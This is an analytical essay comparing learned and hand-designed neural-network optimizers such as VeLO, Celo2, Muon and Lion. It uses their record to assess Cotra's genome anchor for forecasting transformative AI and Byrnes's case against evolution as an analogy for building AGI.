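The first AlgoPerf competition had one track for optimizers with tuning and another for optimizers without it. As *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes, the organizers also drew held-out variants of the workloads at random, which made it harder to win by fitting the known ones. Hand-designed methods won both tracks. Distributed Shampoo won the track with tuning, and Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the learning-rate schedule with a form of weight averaging, won the track without it. The second result matters for VeLO because VeLO's main attraction is that it needs no tuning. Unlike VeLO, Schedule-Free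 AdamW also doesn't need to know the length of the run in advance.

The 2025 comparison by Wen and colleagues is the most careful available for language models. They started each optimizer from settings close to its inventors' own, changed one setting at a time, and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. They repeated this for six combinations of model size and data. To measure speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens. If Muon reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, Muon's speedup is 1.3.

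The best speedup falls from 1.4 at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 at 1.2 billion, which cuts the saving in tokens from 29% to 9%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with 20 tokens per weight. At 1.2 billion weights and 193 billion tokens, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten language benchmarks and the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98%, so the remaining speedup had no visible effect on their scores.

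With eight or more times the usual amount of data, SOAP overtook Muon on some models, and the speedups of the matrix-based optimizers generally grew with the amount of data. Developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, so the saving in practice could be somewhat larger than the 7-billion prediction.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) appeared at about the same time but ranked two modified versions of Adam, AdEMAMix and MARS, above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The other group did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. AdEMAMix and MARS mainly reduce gradient noise, which helps most with small batches.

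The comparison by Wen and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt many claimed speedups, including those of learned optimizers. Many papers took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, but tuning just the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A reported twofold speedup over AdamW may therefore be due entirely to a poorly chosen learning rate for AdamW.

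This makes Celo2's lead over AdamW at 1.3 billion weights look even weaker. AdamW ran there with a learning rate of 0.0002. At 520 million weights, Wen and colleagues generally found that the best rates were between 0.004 and 0.008, which is 20 to 40 times as high. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the best rate depends on batch size and other details, but the gap is large enough to suggest that AdamW's rate may have been too low.

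Their work also casts doubt on comparisons made during a run, because optimizers can change rank several times while the learning rate falls. Only the final loss is a reliable guide. Moudgil and colleagues point out that Celo2 was ahead of Muon for most of the GPT-2 run, but by this standard only the tie at the end counts.

ELO's results fit the pattern of gains that shrink as models grow. With ELO, Celo2 beat Muon on two small language models but lost to it on the large one. If learned optimizers lose their advantage with size as hand-designed ones do, tests on small models will always overstate how useful they are for the runs that use the most compute.

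### What large training runs use

Until recently, AdamW was the standard choice for training large language models. In 2025, Wen and colleagues could name only one notable exception, Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained with a variant of Muon. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 followed in 2026. Less than two years after a blog post introduced Muon, it was used in some of the largest published training runs.

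These developers chose Muon at sizes where the fitted curve predicts no benefit. That curve is extrapolated from models with at most 1.2 billion weights, so it may be wrong at a trillion. Muon also stores one average per weight where Adam stores two, which saves memory even without a speedup. But we can't infer the size of $s$ from adoption alone, and no company is likely to pay for a second, equally well-tuned run with AdamW just to measure it.

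No large published training run appears to have used an optimizer that contains a learned neural network. The largest attempt on a language model was VeLO's own test at 8 billion weights, where it was unstable and lost to an untuned baseline. The largest successful one was Celo2's run at 1.3 billion weights, which used about one three-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Both runs were meant to test the optimizer rather than produce a model for use. Companies often keep their training methods secret, so there may be unpublished cases. However, *Pylo* describes VeLO as "seldom used", and in July 2026 Huang and colleagues wrote that hand-designed optimizers remain dominant in practice.

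Lion is the exception if we count rules found by program search. Google has used it in production for its search-ads model. On image models, Chen and colleagues reported the same quality with as little as one-fifth of the pretraining compute. At that rate, using Lion for training that would otherwise take 3,750 TPU-days would save the 3,000 TPU-days spent finding it. Google may well have saved that much already, though it has published no figures. On language models, however, Lion ranged from slightly ahead of AdamW to 5% behind it in tests by Wen and colleagues.

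PyLO attributes the low adoption of learned optimizers partly to software. Before the PyLO library, the best learned optimizers had no PyTorch version and no convenient way to share trained meta-parameters, and their steps were very slow. These problems were obstacles to using VeLO on small and medium-sized models, where it could have saved users a lot of tuning. They explain much less about the low adoption on large models, because developers of those models were willing to write new distributed code for Muon. They would presumably do the same for a learned optimizer that saved 10% of a run costing millions of dollars.

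## What the record says about outer-loop search for learners

Learned optimizers are also relevant to whether an outer search could find a complete learning system, not only a better way to update weights. The usual argument that it could is that evolution already has. Natural selection involves no understanding of learning, yet it produced brains that can learn chess or algebra within one lifetime.

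In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. TAI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made several estimates, each starting from a different biological quantity. One of them, the genome anchor, treats evolution as the outer loop and a lifetime as the inner loop.

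### The genome anchor

Under Cotra's genome anchor, a transformative system has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, or $7.5 \times 10^8$, though Cotra allows for a factor of 1,000 in either direction. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains. That space is far smaller than the space of all possible brains, and researchers might be able to search a similarly small one.

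The computation for training is a product of three numbers:

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

$F$ is the number of operations the system performs per second of experience. Cotra uses $10^{16}$, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. $H$ is how much experience it takes to score the system once. She assumes between 1 and 32 years, with an average of about five, to match the length of a generation in evolution. $D$ is the number of times the system is scored, which she derives from the number of parameters using a scaling law for existing neural networks.

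Her median for $C$ is about $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations. Five years is $1.6 \times 10^8$ seconds, so one simulated lifetime takes $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about five times as many as were used to train GPT-3. The median is therefore equivalent to roughly two billion lifetimes, or 2.5 per parameter.

| Estimate | Parameters | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| Genome anchor | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10³³ |
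| Ordinary neural network, scored over similarly long periods | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution anchor: all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | No assumption | 10⁴¹ |

Using a compact rule instead of an ordinary network makes the estimate about 30,000 times lower, so the genome anchor depends heavily on whether researchers can find such a rule.

Cotra doubted this anchor. An ordinary network performs between 1 and 100 operations per parameter at each step, while a genome-like design would need millions. She thought researchers would have to either understand how the genome builds a brain or invent something equally efficient. She also thought that meta-learning should have had more impressive results by 2020 if the anchor were right. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. Cotra considered a learner about a tenth the size of a mouse brain, with as many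 parameters as the mouse genome has bytes. She estimated that a search for one that learns a new video game within an hour would take $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations and cost about $2.25 million. Several groups had tried to build fast learners of this kind, and none had succeeded.

According to Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra gave her biological anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that they are all far too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. That error affects her forecast dates, but it isn't evidence about whether a search can find a compact learner.

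### Four premises

To get from learned optimizers to the genome anchor, one needs four premises:

1. A search over training runs can find a compact rule that learns well.
2. The rule keeps working far from the tasks used in the search.
3. People can afford the search.
4. What is true of update rules is also true of whole learners, where the search has to find the architecture, the objective and the use of memory as well.

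The evidence for the first premise is good, and it gets weaker down the list.

### How compact the rules are

Celo2's meta-parameters are the weights of its small network, plus a constant for each unit:

$$(28 \times 8 + 8) + (8 \times 8 + 8) + (8 + 1) = 313.$$

Most of VeLO's meta-parameters are in its LSTM. An LSTM with 512 units computes four groups of 512 values, each from 512 inputs, 512 remembered values and a constant:

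$$4 \times 512 \times (512 + 512 + 1) = 2{,}099{,}200$$

The layers that prepare the LSTM's inputs add about 0.3 million parameters. Each weight set in VeLO's bank adds about 700 more, with about 190 in the set itself and 513 connecting it to the LSTM. With a few hundred sets, the total is roughly 2.5 million.

| System | Numbers set by the search | Storage | Genome figure divided by this count |
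|---|---|---|---|
| Celo2 | 313 | 1.25 kilobytes | 2.4 million |
| VeLO | About 2.5 million | About 10 megabytes | About 300 |
| Genome anchor | 750 million | 750 megabytes | 1 |

The storage column uses four bytes per meta-parameter, while Cotra equates a parameter with one byte. Measured in bytes, VeLO is only about 75 times smaller than the genome. VeLO's meta-parameter count also falls within Cotra's range, which starts at 750,000.

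These counts show that a very small rule can direct the training of a very large network. When Celo2 trained a model with 1.3 billion weights, each of Celo2's 313 numbers took part in more than two billion operations per training step, well beyond the ratio that Cotra considered very hard to achieve. Celo2 reaches this ratio by using the same numbers for every weight, much as every cell in a body carries the same genome.

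But the counts don't measure how much each rule had to specify. The genome contains instructions for the whole body, and Cotra notes that a more careful estimate would include only the part relevant to brain development. Celo2's 313 numbers leave out everything people supplied: the 28 inputs, the averaging constants, the orthogonalization, the learning-rate schedule, and the model's architecture, loss function and data. Evolution had to find the equivalents of all these. Counting the code around Celo2's small network would shrink the gap a great deal.

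A compact rule may also transfer better because it has less room to memorize the tasks it was trained on. When Moudgil and colleagues widened Celo2's layers beyond eight units, its loss on a language model rose slightly, to 3.869 with 32 units. The differences are small, and each comes from a single search. They ran these searches on only four image tasks, so a wider range of tasks might favor a larger rule.

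### How far the rules reach

Human brains evolved long before writing existed, yet they can learn to read. No learned optimizer has shown nearly as much ability to generalize. VeLO fell behind on large models, and Celo2 generalized further partly because people removed the learning rate and the size of each step from what the search had to learn.

Those human choices had large effects. Moudgil and colleagues tried five ways of normalizing the size of Celo2's updates, and the loss on a small language model ranged from 3.812 to 4.084. In a separate test on GPT-2, replacing Muon's running average with the learned network improved the loss by only 0.0005. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because the models differ, but the choice of normalization clearly mattered more than the learned part.

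The case for search is also weaker because the searches that took a few GPU-hours came after years of work that showed which inputs help, why long unrolls fail and how to rescale tasks. Celo2 also borrowed from Muon. Someone who started in 1991 with a modern GPU and no knowledge of these results would probably not have found Celo2 in 4.5 hours.

Celo2's training tasks were also narrow, drawn from four sets of tiny images. In the evolution anchor, by contrast, Cotra assumes an average of $10^{21}$ animals alive at any time over hundreds of millions of years, and they had to find food, avoid predators and compete with other evolving animals. Celo2's learned rule can train a language model, which is impressive, but every supervised task gives an optimizer the same kind of input, a gradient that shows which way is downhill. A whole learner gets no such standard input. It has to work out what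 to pay attention to and what counts as an error, and these differ much more from one environment to another.

The length of the tasks matters for the same reason. Cotra describes two views of how a system might acquire skills that take months or years to use. The first is that the system learns mostly from short tasks, and what it learns transfers to long ones. The second is that some training must take place over long periods, especially for the skill of learning complex new things efficiently. The genome anchor fits the second view. Cotra initially leaned towards that view but ended up very uncertain.

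Learned optimizers give some support to both. Celo2 handled a run 25 times as long as any in its search, but μLO eventually diverged in a long run, and very short unrolls favor steps that are too small. Learned optimizers trained on short tasks have generalized surprisingly well, but usually only after people added normalization, a schedule or longer meta-training runs. Even the longest of these runs took much less computation than a simulated lifetime.

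### What a search for a whole learner would cost

The searches of 2026 were feasible because each trial took very little compute. Celo2's search ran 80 million inner steps in segments of 50, all on very small networks, which gave its outer loop 1.6 million scores for setting 313 numbers. If each score had required one of Cotra's simulated lifetimes, the search would have taken about $2.6 \times 10^{30}$ operations, or eight million times as many as GPT-3's training.

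Celo2's search also used about 5,000 scores per meta-parameter, while the genome anchor's median implies only 2.5. If a search for 750 million parameters needed 5,000 scores for each, the total would rise from $3 \times 10^{33}$ to about $6 \times 10^{36}$ operations. This is a rough comparison, because nobody tried to minimize the number of scores for Celo2, and a score after 50 steps is much noisier than one after a lifetime. Still, Cotra herself warned that a search for a genome-like rule might not be able to use exact gradients, which were used to train the networks behind her scaling law. Most recent searches for learned optimizers relied on evolution strategies, which get noisier as the number of meta-parameters grows.

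Backpropagation could reduce the number of trials. The KAIST optimizer of October 2026 needed only 64 outer steps for its 37,389 meta-parameters. However, it is unclear how much the search contributed, and the runs were short enough to avoid the most severe exploding gradients.

VeLO's search is the largest in the record. The genome anchor's median is about 20 billion times as much compute, if VeLO's chips were mostly TPU v4i and ran at 10% of their peak speed. Meta-training has taken less compute since VeLO because of better designs and smaller tasks. That reduction is little evidence of how much compute a search needs when its trials have to be long.

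### Byrnes's case against the evolution analogy

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people won't build a general learner this way. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argues against a scenario in which (1) an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm, (2) the search does most of the real design work, so programmers can't say why the result learns, and (3) the inner algorithm is then generally intelligent without further help from the search. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have at most two of these three features.

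He prefers to compare the genome to source code. In this analogy, a lifetime of learning corresponds to training a model, and engineers take the place of evolution. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than searching over body plans for many generations. People also invented the standard learning algorithms directly.

His explanation is that automated design suits algorithms that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second but has to capture what thousands of objects look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run and rests on a few simple principles, such as gradient descent.

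Byrnes's strongest argument concerns slow inner runs. If a candidate learner needed weeks or months to build a common-sense picture of the world from nothing, the outer loop would get only a few dozen results, enough to tune some settings but not to invent an algorithm. Byrnes expects that programmers wouldn't wait for the outer loop, but would look at each result, form a hypothesis and change the design themselves. Something like this happened with VeLO, whose team repeatedly intervened during meta-training even though the inner runs were short.

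Researchers can get around this argument by searching on quick tasks and relying on the learned rules to transfer to slow ones. The argument's strength therefore depends on how well the rules transfer, and results on that are mixed.

Byrnes also expects a learner found by search to run slowly, perhaps by orders of magnitude. If it needs a memory that its architecture lacks, it has to imitate one with the available operations, such as matrix multiplication. One commenter on his post argued that researchers could keep the slowdown well below tenfold by choosing an architecture that suits the hardware. Learned optimizers fit both accounts. They were very slow in ordinary PyTorch code, and PyLO's rewrite removed most of the delay. But the rewrite was possible because people had designed the calculation and the search had set only its constants.

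### Replies and counterexamples

Other commenters objected that Byrnes had overlooked existing work, including AutoML-Zero and the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning. Byrnes answered that the Co-Reyes search had produced only a loss function, which by his calculation contains at most 104 bits of information. To run the algorithm, he said, someone would still have to write thousands of lines of code based on what people know about reinforcement learning. He also wasn't surprised that the search found a known algorithm, because the researchers had made sure that the search space included known algorithms.

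By the same measure, Celo2's meta-parameters take up about 10,000 bits and VeLO's about 80 million. These are upper limits, since many of the bits may not affect how the optimizer behaves. But VeLO is closer to a design that nobody understands than a short formula is, and Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering its techniques as an open question.

LPG and DiscoRL are better counterexamples, and DiscoRL comes closest in the record to a search for a whole learner. LPG's outer loop did a real part of the design when it turned a vector with no assigned meaning into something much like a value function. But people chose to give the rule that vector for both the current and the next state, which bootstrapping requires. They also chose the agent's network and the optimizer that applied the updates.

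Commenters raised GPT-3 as another kind of counterexample. It can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights, so gradient descent had already produced a learner of sorts. Byrnes replied that the model can't keep building on what it learns from its prompt, if only because prompt length is limited. One commenter had suggested looking at the trend towards longer prompts. The limit has since grown from about 2,000 tokens to a million or more in some models, which makes Byrnes's reply weaker than it was in 2021.

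GPT-3 only partly supports the genome anchor, though. Its 175 billion weights are more than 200 times the genome figure, and they store facts as well as an ability to learn. Its training also had much richer feedback than most meta-training, with a score on every token and an exact gradient for every weight. If outer searches do produce whole learners, they may need such feedback, which an evolution-like search doesn't provide.

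The same commenter drew a milder conclusion than Byrnes from the weak progress in meta-learning. The commenter took this progress to suggest that a fully automated search would take closer to $10^{33}$ operations than $10^{28}$, not that it would never work. The higher figure is close to the genome anchor's median.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* challenges a more dramatic use of the analogy, in which gradient descent creates an inner learner that then gains abilities far faster than gradient descent could add them. This has not happened with learned optimizers. When they do beat well-tuned competitors, the gains on large models have been small.

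Unlike Byrnes, Metz and colleagues expect learning to replace hand design in nearly every part of machine learning that people still design, including loss functions, regularizers and training curricula. They point out that learned features replaced hand-designed ones once there was enough compute and data. Critics of Byrnes made a similar case, citing Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods with more compute eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge. Byrnes instead reads the essay as a warning against writing facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, into a program, and he notes that all its success stories use learning algorithms that people wrote.

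Since 2022, DiscoRL has replaced a hand-designed loss function with a learned one and done better on Atari, as Metz and colleagues would have predicted. But Celo2, VeLO's most successful successor, has a smaller learned part than VeLO, and Moudgil and colleagues left a general learned schedule to future work. They present their method as a way to build on hand-designed advances such as Muon, but still hope that more data and compute will improve the learned part.
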